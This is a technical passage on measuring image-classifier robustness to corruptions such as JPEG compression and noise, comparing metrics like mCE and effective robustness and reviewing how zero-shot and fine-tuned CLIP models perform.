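The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet, the baseline, scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of error rates.

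The relative mCE applies the same idea to the drop:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets. Read literally, that version subtracts the clean error once instead of five times. This can change the result a great deal, as it does for ResNet-50, which misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The table gives ResNet-50's relative scores on three corruptions. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from its published corruption errors, which are rounded.

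| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% | 64 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% | 133 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% | 108 |

Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet but loses 23 points of accuracy where AlexNet loses 17. Its corruption error is therefore better than AlexNet's and its relative corruption error is worse. (Without the brackets, the relative figure for JPEG would be 81 instead of 133, and the disagreement would vanish.)

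Across the benchmark, mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, but relative mCE did not improve. In their 2018 draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that gains in accuracy explained most of the apparent gains in robustness. However, a network can be more accurate on clean images and still make more errors on corrupted ones. SqueezeNet, a small network, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but it misclassifies about 81% of JPEG-compressed images, which gives it a corruption error of 134.

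Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruptions unequally. One extra percentage point of error adds 1.8 to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise, because AlexNet's error on brightness is lower. The imbalance is larger in the relative version, where the same point adds 7.7 for brightness and 2.0 for impulse noise, because AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under brightness changes but by 49 under impulse noise. A model could improve its relative mCE considerably through a small gain on one of the mildest corruptions. It seems wise to check the separate corruption scores before drawing strong conclusions from a difference of a point or two.

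### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness because accuracy on the standard test set confounds comparisons of robustness. In symbols,

$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Here Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference images, such as the clean ImageNet test set, and Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted images. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that a baseline model with the same reference accuracy would have.

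To find β, Taori and colleagues take only standard models, meaning those that nobody designed for robustness and that saw no training data beyond ImageNet's 1,000-class set. They convert each model's two accuracies with the logit function,

$$\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

and fit a straight line to the converted values. For a new model, they convert its reference accuracy, read the prediction off the line and convert that back into an accuracy.

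For models A and B, a baseline that predicts 35% and 62% is roughly

$$\text{logit}(\beta(a)) = 0.99\,\text{logit}(a) - 1.23$$

For a model with 35% clean accuracy, an ordinary straight line through the same two points would predict an impossible −5.5%, while the logit line predicts 14%. On the logit scale, a rise from 95% to 97% also counts as a bigger step than one from 50% to 52%, which makes sense because the first removes two fifths of the remaining errors.

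A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both clean and corrupted images. If an intervention cut B's clean accuracy from 85% to 65% and its corrupted accuracy from 58% to 40%, its effective robustness would rise from −4 to +5. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images after the intervention minus accuracy on them before it. This measure is unrelated to relative mCE. They want a useful intervention to score above zero on both effective and relative robustness.

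Effective and relative robustness can disagree in practice. ImageNet-Vid-Robust tests whether classifiers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, which is a natural shift. On this test, models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than expected but were still much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

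The natural starting model for fine-tuned CLIP is the zero-shot model. Relative robustness then shows whether fine-tuning helped on corrupted images, and effective robustness indicates how much of the change goes beyond the gain in general accuracy.

### Does the trend hold for corruptions?

Effective robustness only makes sense if clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well among ordinary models, as it does for several natural shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested thousands of models and fitted lines much as above, but used the probit function (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function) instead of the logit. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, clean accuracy explained almost all of the variation between models, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every model fell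 exactly on the line.

Corruptions follow a linear trend less consistently. On CIFAR-10-C, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness. They also present snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic transformation, spatter and saturate as clean linear fits, but not JPEG compression or speckle noise. For Gaussian noise the R² was only 0.44, and several other corruptions showed no linear trend. Many corruptions followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and they leave the reason as an open question.

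Even on full-sized images the scatter can be large. These five ordinary networks from Taori and colleagues' testbed have almost the same clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 38.8% | +1.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 35.0% | +0.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 69.4% | 30.9% | −0.5 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 28.6% | −0.3 |
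| VGG-13 | 69.9% | 28.5% | −0.3 |

The models are within 1.5 points of one another on ImageNetV2 once clean accuracy is accounted for, but up to 10 points apart on the corruptions. If the baseline for corruptions passed through the models' average of 32.4%, GoogLeNet would have an effective robustness of about +6 and VGG-13 of about −4, although nobody tried to make either of them robust. The hypothetical scores of A and B are no larger than that, so on a real corruption benchmark they might reflect only a difference in architecture.

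Larger effective robustness values are harder to dismiss, such as the +14.2 on ImageNet-C that Taori and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, or the +13.3 for one trained directly on four of the benchmark's corruptions. Comparing CLIP before and after fine-tuning also avoids much of the difficulty, because the architecture stays the same. The change in effective robustness is therefore more trustworthy than either value alone, although it still depends on the slope of the baseline.

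Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the difference between corruptions. Imagine two classes whose images form round Gaussian clouds of spread σ, centred on μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights w has accuracy

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\|w\|\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal cumulative function. If a shift multiplies the signal μ by α and the spread σ by γ, the quantity in brackets changes by the factor α/γ for every classifier. On probit axes all the models therefore stay on one straight line with slope α/γ. The full version of the theorem also lets the centres move in a random direction, which hardly matters when there are many dimensions and the classifier has no information about that direction.

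The argument fails when the noise has a different shape from the data. In photographs, coarse structure varies much more than fine detail. Suppose one classifier relies on a coarse feature with signal 2 and spread 2, and another on a fine feature with signal 0.2 and spread 0.2. Both have a signal-to-spread ratio of 1, so both are 84% accurate. Adding noise of spread 0.2 to each feature barely affects the first classifier, whose ratio becomes 2/√(4 + 0.04) = 0.995. The second classifier's ratio falls to 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.71, which lowers its accuracy to 76%. Clean accuracy could not have predicted this difference, because it was the same for both classifiers.

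If the noise were instead proportional to each feature's spread, both classifiers would lose the same amount. Miller and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Their experiment covers only Gaussian noise, but JPEG compression might separate models in a similar way, since it also damages fine detail more than coarse structure.

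Reference accuracy doesn't always reliably predict accuracy under natural shifts either. When models trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals were tested on slides from another, the R² between the two accuracies was about 0.40, and models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from chance to 95% on the new one. For wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different linear trend from models trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the relationship negative, so that models with higher reference accuracy do worse on the shifted data. A published trend therefore may not hold for a team whose labels contain many mistakes.

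CLIP raises a further difficulty because the baseline models trained on ImageNet and the zero-shot model did not. Miller and colleagues found that both CLIP models they tested were well above the line on ImageNet's natural shifts. Part of such an advantage may arise because the zero-shot model could not adapt to the peculiarities of the reference images. Similarly, when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without further training, the gap between the original test set and a newly collected one shrank but did not disappear. It is less clear whether this explanation applies to ImageNet-C, because its corrupted images are made from the reference set and share many of its peculiarities.

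Taori and colleagues also used effective robustness to show that robustness to corruption often fails to carry over to natural shift. Among the models they tested other than standard baselines, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was about zero for ObjectNet but 0.61 for the individual frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. For the saved versions of JPEG compression and speckle noise, the correlations with ImageNetV2 were 0.09 and 0.08, while brightness reached 0.56. Despite this higher correlation, models trained on brightened images gained no substantial effective robustness on newly collected datasets.

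### Measures that need no labels

Fitting β takes a whole collection of baseline models for the same task, which the reserve is unlikely to have. It may not even have labels for most of its pictures. It can still corrupt any photograph and see how far the embedding moves. With g as the image encoder and P(x, k) as photograph x corrupted at setting k, the simplest measure is the cosine similarity

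$$\cos\big(g(x),\, g(P(x,k))\big)$$

which equals 1 if the embedding does not move at all.

Liu and colleagues also compare all versions of a photograph, from uncorrupted to heavily corrupted. Their cosine measure takes the two versions whose embeddings are furthest apart and computes (1 − cos)/2, which runs from 0 for no movement to 1 for opposite embeddings. The result can differ a lot from a comparison with the clean image. If the embeddings of two corrupted versions each have a cosine of 0.9 with that of the clean photograph but moved in opposite directions from it, their cosine with each other is 0.62.

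DivergenceRadius, their preferred measure, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the versions:

$$\min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\big\|g(P(x,k)) - c\big\|_2$$

where c is the centre of the ball. Because all embeddings have length 1, the radius also lies between 0 and 1. In practice, Liu and colleagues take five equally spaced settings of each corruption and compute the ball from those.

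Liu and colleagues argue that a good measure should stay between 0 and 1, never improve when more settings are added, ignore rotations of the embedding space, equal 0 when the embeddings don't move, and equal 1 when they spread out so evenly that they sum to zero. The cosine measure fails the last requirement. Three embeddings at 120° to one another sum to zero, but each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so the measure equals 0.75. DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings, equals 1. With only two versions of a photograph, the choice hardly matters because the radius is exactly the square root of the cosine measure. The fully spread-out case did not occur in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the practical advantage of DivergenceRadius is probably small.

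Adding settings can enlarge the ball but never shrink it, so a radius measured over JPEG qualities 50 to 90 is not comparable with one measured over qualities 10 to 90. Papers that use different ranges can therefore report different radii for the same model.

A stable embedding can still be classified wrongly. An encoder that gave every photograph the same embedding would have a perfect radius of 0 but would classify photographs no better than chance. The CLIP model in Liu and colleagues' zero-shot test classifies 68.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, so even if corruption never moved its embeddings, it would still get the other 31.6% wrong at every severity.

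The direction in which an embedding moves also matters, as the compressed heron example showed. In the sharp photograph, "heron" led "egret" by 0.03. Suppose the two caption embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, which puts them 0.45 apart. A corrupted photograph whose embedding has a cosine of 0.99 with the clean one has moved by 0.14. In the worst direction, that movement reduces the heron's lead by about 0.14 × 0.45 = 0.06, twice the amount needed to change the answer. In a random direction in 512 dimensions, it would typically change the lead by about 0.003. Real corruptions presumably fall somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the cosine alone.

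Comparing predictions instead of embeddings avoids the problem of direction. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the flip probability as the chance that the predicted class changes between consecutive frames of a sequence, such as a picture sliding sideways one pixel at a time. For noise, they compare each noisy frame with the clean one. This measure also needs no labels, but a model that makes the same mistake on every frame gets a perfect score, and a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a failure.

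Embedding measures can still help forecast accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on perturbed images falls roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius grows. They fitted a line on half of a labelled dataset and predicted accuracy on the other half with low error. The reserve could fit its own line on a few hundred labelled photographs, then monitor accuracy on the rest without labels. It would have to refit the line after fine-tuning, because training may push the classes further apart, and an embedding could then move further before the predicted class changed.

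## How zero-shot CLIP responds to corrupted images

Zero-shot CLIP loses accuracy under all 15 standard corruptions. The loss ranges from about one percentage point to more than fifty, depending on the corruption, its strength, the image size and the encoder. These losses are the baseline for judging whether fine-tuning made CLIP more or less robust.

### JPEG compression and image size

*Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (Chen, Namboodiri and Padget, 2023) tests all nine image encoders that OpenAI released with CLIP. The test images come from two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and were saved at JPEG quality 75, 50 and 25. The table gives the results for five of the encoders. In a name such as ViT-B/32, B means a base-size transformer (L means large) and 32 is the width of its patches in pixels. ResNet-50x64 is a convolutional network that needs roughly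 64 times the computation of a ResNet-50.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10, original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 | STL-10, original | STL-10, quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.883 | 0.721 | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.905 | 0.770 | 0.657 | 0.485 | 0.983 | 0.905 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.954 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.613 | 0.992 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.469 | 0.356 | 0.948 | 0.814 |
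| ResNet-50x64 | 0.835 | 0.678 | 0.587 | 0.454 | 0.985 | 0.925 |

The scores are average precision over the ten classes, not accuracy, but the two seem to be close. ViT-B/16 scores 0.905 on the original CIFAR-10 images, and *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 90.1% for the same encoder. *BATCLIP* also reports 59.4% at the harshest JPEG setting of CIFAR-10-C, quality 40, which is about what interpolating between the scores at quality 50 and 25 would give.

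ViT-B/32 loses 41 points on CIFAR-10 and only 9 on STL-10, probably because of image size. An STL-10 picture is 96 pixels square and holds 144 JPEG blocks, compared with 16 in a CIFAR-10 picture. After enlargement to 224 pixels, a block is about 19 pixels wide in an STL-10 picture and 56 in a CIFAR-10 picture. The tasks are similar, since the two sets share nine of their ten classes (STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs).

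The encoder's score falls by 41 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on STL-10, but this gap exaggerates the difference because the STL-10 score starts so close to perfect. The shortfall from a perfect score grows by a factor of 4.5 on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on STL-10. On the logit scale, the fall on STL-10 is about three quarters of the fall on CIFAR-10.

ImageNet-C gives better evidence that image size matters. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression, averaged over the five severities, cut the accuracy of the same ViT-B/32 from 63.4% to 46.6%. The model kept 74% of its clean accuracy, compared with 54% on CIFAR-10 at quality 25, even though all five ImageNet-C severities use quality 25 or lower and it had to choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten. But ImageNet-C pictures are larger, with 784 blocks each, so the small size of CIFAR-10 pictures probably explains a large part of the CIFAR-10 result.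 Shrinking the STL-10 photographs to 32 pixels before compressing them would test this more directly.

Increasing the model's input size does not make up for the missing pixels. Chen and colleagues also tested a ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel inputs, which scored slightly lower at quality 25 than the 224-pixel version on both datasets.

Image size seems to matter for other corruptions too. Chandhok and Tandon (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?*, compared CIFAR-10 with larger photographs from the 20-class PASCAL VOC dataset. A CLIP transformer classified about 94% of the clean images correctly on both. Under Gaussian noise at severity 2, its accuracy was 34% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on PASCAL VOC. However, this appears to be a course project, and some of its numbers are odd. For example, it reports 44% for CLIP's ResNet-101 on clean CIFAR-10 images, while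 Maharana and colleagues found 78.8%. The direction of the size effect is believable, but I would put little weight on its magnitude.

### Noise, blur and the strength of the corruption

Noise lowers zero-shot ViT-B/16's accuracy more than compression does at severity 5, the benchmark's highest level. The table gives Maharana and colleagues' accuracies.

| Corruption at severity 5 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
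|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.1% | 67.7% |
| Brightness | 84.5% | 54.2% |
| Fog | 70.2% | 35.9% |
| Contrast | 62.4% | 17.2% |
| JPEG compression | 59.4% | 33.3% |
| Pixelation | 47.7% | 31.0% |
| Frosted glass blur | 40.9% | 15.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 37.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 61.2% | 24.5% |

Gaussian noise is the worst of the 15 corruptions on both test sets, but the order of the others differs. Low contrast is among the milder corruptions on CIFAR-10-C and among the severe ones on ImageNet-C. Pixelation is among the severe ones on CIFAR-10-C and the milder ones on ImageNet-C, which fits with the small size of the CIFAR-10 images.

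Accuracy falls steadily as severity rises, and for most corruptions Maharana and colleagues already saw a noticeable drop at severity 1. Noise pulls away from compression towards the end of the scale. Averaged over the five severities of ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues' figures for ViT-B/16 are 39.5% under Gaussian noise and 50.0% under JPEG compression, a gap of about 10 points. At severity 5 the gap is 22 points. (The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues averaged 80 captions per class and Maharana and colleagues used one.)

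Neither group tested speckle noise, since it is one of the four extra corruptions. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) tested it in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, but on segmentation, where the model labels every part of the image instead of the whole. Their MaskCLIP compares the features that CLIP's last attention layer computes at each location with the captions, without any training. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. On clean PASCAL Context images, MaskCLIP scores 21.7 with ViT-B/16 and 18.5 with ResNet-50.

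| Severity | Speckle, ViT-B/16 | JPEG, ViT-B/16 | Gaussian noise, ViT-B/16 | Speckle, ResNet-50 | JPEG, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

Speckle noise is harder than JPEG compression at every severity and easier than Gaussian noise. At severity 5, ViT-B/16 keeps 67% of its clean score under compression, 53% under speckle noise and 31% under Gaussian noise. Speckle noise has the larger σ at severity 5 (0.60 against 0.38), but it scales with brightness, so it is weaker than Gaussian noise on any pixel below about 0.63, which is consistent with its smaller effect. The same order may not hold for classification, because segmentation depends on local detail that a classifier can sometimes do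 without, and a clean segmentation score of 21.7 leaves a lot of room for other errors.

Accuracy falls much less when the corruptions are milder. Liu and colleagues tested a zero-shot ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with settings meant to reflect realistic editing, such as JPEG quality between 30 and 70. Its accuracy was 68.4% on clean images and fell by 3.3 points under JPEG compression and 2.4 under Gaussian noise with σ between 0.02 and 0.10. Blur reduced accuracy more, by 8.3 points for defocus and 9.4 for frosted glass. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, the model's accuracy was 92.0% on clean images and fell by 4.6 points under compression, 5.4 under noise and 12.7 under frost.

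Liu and colleagues conclude that the foundation models they tested are generally not robust. That seems a bit strong for a loss of three points, although people who work with badly focused pictures have more reason to worry. Whether noise or blur is the bigger problem also differs between the benchmark severities and these milder ranges, so any ranking of corruptions depends partly on the settings researchers chose.

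### CLIP compared with supervised models

Wang and colleagues compared four CLIP models with networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels. They used the saved ImageNet-C files and averaged the results over the five severity levels.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | Average of 15 corruptions | JPEG | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.1% | 39.2% | 53.4% | 29.3% |
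| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 26.7% | 32.4% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Supervised | 77.4% | 44.1% | 59.3% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.3% | 32.1% | 39.5% | 24.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 78.7% | 50.8% | 64.1% | 44.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4% | 40.3% | 46.6% | 37.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.2% | 60.1% | 69.6% | 54.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 68.4% | 43.9% | 50.0% | 39.5% |

Across the four architectures and 15 corruptions, CLIP is more accurate than the supervised model in only one of 60 comparisons (ViT-B/32 under snow). But CLIP is also 15 to 16 points less accurate on clean images, and how the two compare after allowing for that depends on the measure. CLIP loses fewer points under corruption than the supervised model in three of the four pairs and about the same number in the fourth. It retains a smaller share of its clean accuracy in all four, though the difference for ViT-B/32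 is tiny (64% against 65%). Wang and colleagues find that CLIP has comparable effective robustness and considerably lower relative robustness, which here means lower accuracy on the corrupted images.

I think zero-shot CLIP is about as robust to corruption as its clean accuracy would predict. The comparison somewhat favours the supervised models, because they were trained on ImageNet and ImageNet-C consists of altered ImageNet photographs. The supervised transformers may also have benefited from extra pretraining or heavy augmentation, since 84.2% accuracy is high for a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet.

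Results are very different under natural shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, CLIP's ViT-B/32 reaches 69.3% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for the supervised version. CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests of natural shift, and its strong performance there doesn't extend to corruptions.

CLIP's predictions are also less stable than those of supervised models. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, measures stability with a mean flip rate, which averages a model's flip probabilities relative to AlexNet's, so that AlexNet scores 100. The supervised ResNet-50 scores 58, while CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 114, worse than AlexNet. For ViT-B/16, the supervised model scores 33 and CLIP scores 65. This may be because the top captions often have nearly equal similarities to the image, as in the heron example.

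Better captions hardly improve zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on corrupted images. When Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-written captions with ones found by an automatic search, average accuracy on ImageNet-C changed by less than one point for every encoder. Maharana and colleagues also saw no drastic change from captions that gave relevant context. Both results suggest that the image encoder is the source of the problem.

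### Transformers and convolutional networks

CLIP's transformers are more robust to corruption than its ResNets, and not because they are more accurate on clean images. In Wang and colleagues' results, ResNet-50x4 is more accurate than ViT-B/32 on clean images (66.3% vs. 63.4%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (34.4% vs. 40.3%). The same is true of ResNet-50x16 and ViT-B/16, with 70.7% vs. 68.4% on clean images and 41.4% vs. 43.9% on corrupted ones.

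ViT-B/16's advantage over ResNet-50x16 varies by corruption. It is large for frosted glass blur, where ViT-B/16 scores 33.2% and ResNet-50x16 23.5%. Erol (2026) reports in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* that Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models and also found that the encoder's architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50x16 does better, scoring 53.6% to ViT-B/16's 50.0%. Chen and colleagues also found that a ResNet, ResNet-50x64, beats ViT-B/16 on STL-10 at JPEG quality 25.

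These ResNets are very large, though. Liu and colleagues count 420 million parameters in ResNet-50x64 and 86 million in ViT-B/16. ViT-L/14, with 304 million, is a fairer comparison, and it beats ResNet-50x64 at every JPEG quality on both of Chen and colleagues' datasets. Liu and colleagues compared models of roughly similar size, measuring embeddings instead of accuracy, and found that the transformers' embeddings changed less under all nine perturbations. Maharana and colleagues suggest that ResNets do worse because they lack global attention, which lets a transformer combine evidence from distant parts of the picture. This is plausible, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of attention.

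Liu and colleagues found that the embeddings of the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14 move more than those of ViT-B/16 under every perturbation. Yet ViT-L/14 is far more accurate on corrupted images. Maharana and colleagues report that it averages 39.6% at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, compared with 24.5% for ViT-B/16. The larger encoder may put the classes further apart, or more of the movement may be in directions that don't affect classification.

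### What happens inside the encoder

Chen and colleagues tried to locate the damage with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from the original picture x and moves in small steps towards the compressed picture x′. At each step it records how sensitive the loss ℓ is to each pixel value, then multiplies the average sensitivity by the change in that value. The contributions add up to the total change in the loss:

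$$\sum_p (x'_p - x_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p}\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt = \ell(x') - \ell(x)$$

In the examples shown, the contributions cluster in particular regions of the image for ResNet-50 but form a grid across the whole image for ViT-B/32. The grid may reflect the transformer's patches, but the method identifies only where compression affected the loss, not the cause.

ViT-B/32 gave a picture of a truck a probability of about 0.90 of being a truck. (The published table has 0.0935, but the changes in loss beside it imply 0.90.) At quality 25, the probability was 0.06 and the model answered "ship". It labeled the second picture, a ship, as an automobile until quality 25, when it answered correctly. ResNet-50 answered "airplane" for both pictures at every reduced quality. Two pictures prove very little, but heavy compression led each encoder to give the truck and the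 ship the same label.

There is a more general finding that would explain such behaviour. Erol reports that Bao and colleagues observed an "embedding variance collapse" in CLIP. As a corruption becomes more severe, the embeddings of images within one class move closer together, and so do the classes themselves. Let μ be the average embedding of all the images, B the variance between the classes (the average squared distance from the class averages to μ) and W the variance within them. Since every embedding has length 1,

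$$\|\mu\|^2 + B + W = 1$$

If both B and W shrink, μ has to get longer, which means that all the embeddings crowd around one shared direction.

This can hurt a zero-shot classifier because its caption embeddings don't change. The lead of "heron" over "egret" is the sum of a shared part, which depends on μ and is the same for every image, and an individual part, which depends on how the image differs from μ. Suppose the shared part is −0.01, slightly favouring "egret", and the individual part is +0.03 for a heron photograph and −0.03 for an egret photograph. The leads are then +0.02 and −0.04, so the model classifies both correctly. If corruption shrinks the individual part to a fifth of its size and leaves the shared part unchanged, the leads become −0.004 and −0.016, and the model classifies both birds as egrets.

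In this example the information is still there, and adding 0.01 to every lead would restore both answers. A linear classifier trained on corrupted images could learn that correction. But if the variance between classes shrinks faster than the variance within them, the classes overlap and only a change to the encoder can help. Overlap may be part of the problem, since the adaptation method in *BATCLIP* gets most of its gain from pushing the class averages apart. Chandhok and Tandon also plotted CIFAR-10 embeddings in two dimensions and saw the classes overlap under heavy snow, but t-SNE plots like theirs distort distances and can't be used to measure variance.

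Embeddings also retain information about how a picture was made. According to Erol's summary, Ramos and colleagues show that visual encoders systematically record traces of how an image was processed and acquired, such as its compression or the camera used, and that these traces can dominate predictions about what the picture shows. For the nature reserve, the embedding of a compressed heron photo might then be closer to that of a compressed egret photo than to that of a sharp heron photo. The shared direction in a variance collapse could partly be such a trace, though this is a guess, with all the heavily compressed pictures moving towards whatever the encoder uses to represent compression.

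### Should web data have taught CLIP to ignore JPEG artefacts?

Chen and colleagues call CLIP's weakness surprising because its 400 million training images must have varied in quality. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data lacked images like those in the synthetic test sets. Both can be partly right because the web is full of JPEGs, but CLIP mostly receives them after they have been shrunk. Shrinking removes most of the block edges, which remain in ImageNet-C and the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. CLIP was therefore probably trained on many shrunken JPEGs but very few images like those in the test sets.

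Exposure to web images might explain why ViT-L/14 loses only 3.3 points at JPEG quality 30 to 70. But it doesn't seem to give CLIP an advantage over supervised models, whose ImageNet photographs also came from the web. In all four of Wang and colleagues' pairs, CLIP loses more points under JPEG compression than the supervised model does, despite starting lower. If exposure were the main cause of robustness, CLIP should do best relative to supervised models on JPEG compression, the corruption most common in its training data. Measured by the share of clean accuracy retained, it does worse relative to them on JPEG compression than on Gaussian noise in every pair, though only slightly for ViT-B/16.

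Segmentation shows the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues trained a supervised ViT-B/16 model that scored 54.5 on clean images, compared with 21.7 for MaskCLIP. At severity 5, the supervised model kept 73% of its clean score under JPEG compression and MaskCLIP kept 67%. Under Gaussian noise at the same severity, the supervised model kept 9% and MaskCLIP kept 31%, so MaskCLIP had the higher score, 6.8 to 5.1.

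Seeing compressed images in training might not be enough to make CLIP robust to compression, because CLIP only had to match images to captions. It never had to give a sharp photograph and a compressed copy the same embedding. Traces of compression could even help with the matching. If heavily compressed images come more often from forums and sharp ones from shops, and the two kinds of site write different captions, an encoder that detects compression will make fewer mistakes. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to keep the embeddings of original and compressed copies close together, its embeddings became more stable.

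The amount of web data alone does not seem to determine how well an image encoder tolerates compression. DINOv2, a family of image encoders from Meta, was trained on 142 million images without captions, about a third as many images as CLIP. Under JPEG compression, Liu and colleagues measured an average DivergenceRadius of 0.038 for DINOv2's ViT-L/14 and 0.084 for CLIP's. Under defocus blur the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. These radii are not perfectly comparable, because one model's embeddings may be more spread out to begin with. Still, they are consistent with the view that tolerance of compression depends on the training objective, and that training on many images of mixed quality does not guarantee it.

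## What fine-tuning does to accuracy on corrupted images

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it much better at ImageNet and, on average, slightly worse at images from other sources. Radford and colleagues found this in 2021 when they trained a linear classifier on top of their best encoder, ViT-L/14@336px.

| Test set | Zero-shot | With a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
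| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Average without ImageNet | 73.3% | 71.8% |

Full fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the other five sets more. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the same encoder, it reached 86.2% on ImageNet, but its average on those five sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. For the smaller ViT-B/16, *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports that accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.7% on ImageNet and fell from 58.4% to 52.8% on the same five sets.

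All five sets in these averages are natural shifts and contain no corrupted images. Wortsman and colleagues chose them because they consider natural shifts more representative of the real world when nobody is attacking the model. The results therefore don't show how fine-tuning would affect accuracy on the nature reserve's compressed heron photos, although they are often cited as showing that fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust.

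Fine-tuning may reduce CLIP's robustness to corruptions less than its robustness to natural shifts, because the model starts with a smaller advantage on corruptions. Zero-shot CLIP is far more robust than supervised models to natural shifts, but only about as robust to corruptions as its clean accuracy would predict.

### Training on all of ImageNet

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested CLIP on both kinds of shift. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), includes ImageNet-C, which they score by plain average accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classifies 38.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly zero-shot and 62.6% after fine-tuning on ImageNet's training set. These figures come from the version of the paper online in October 2026.

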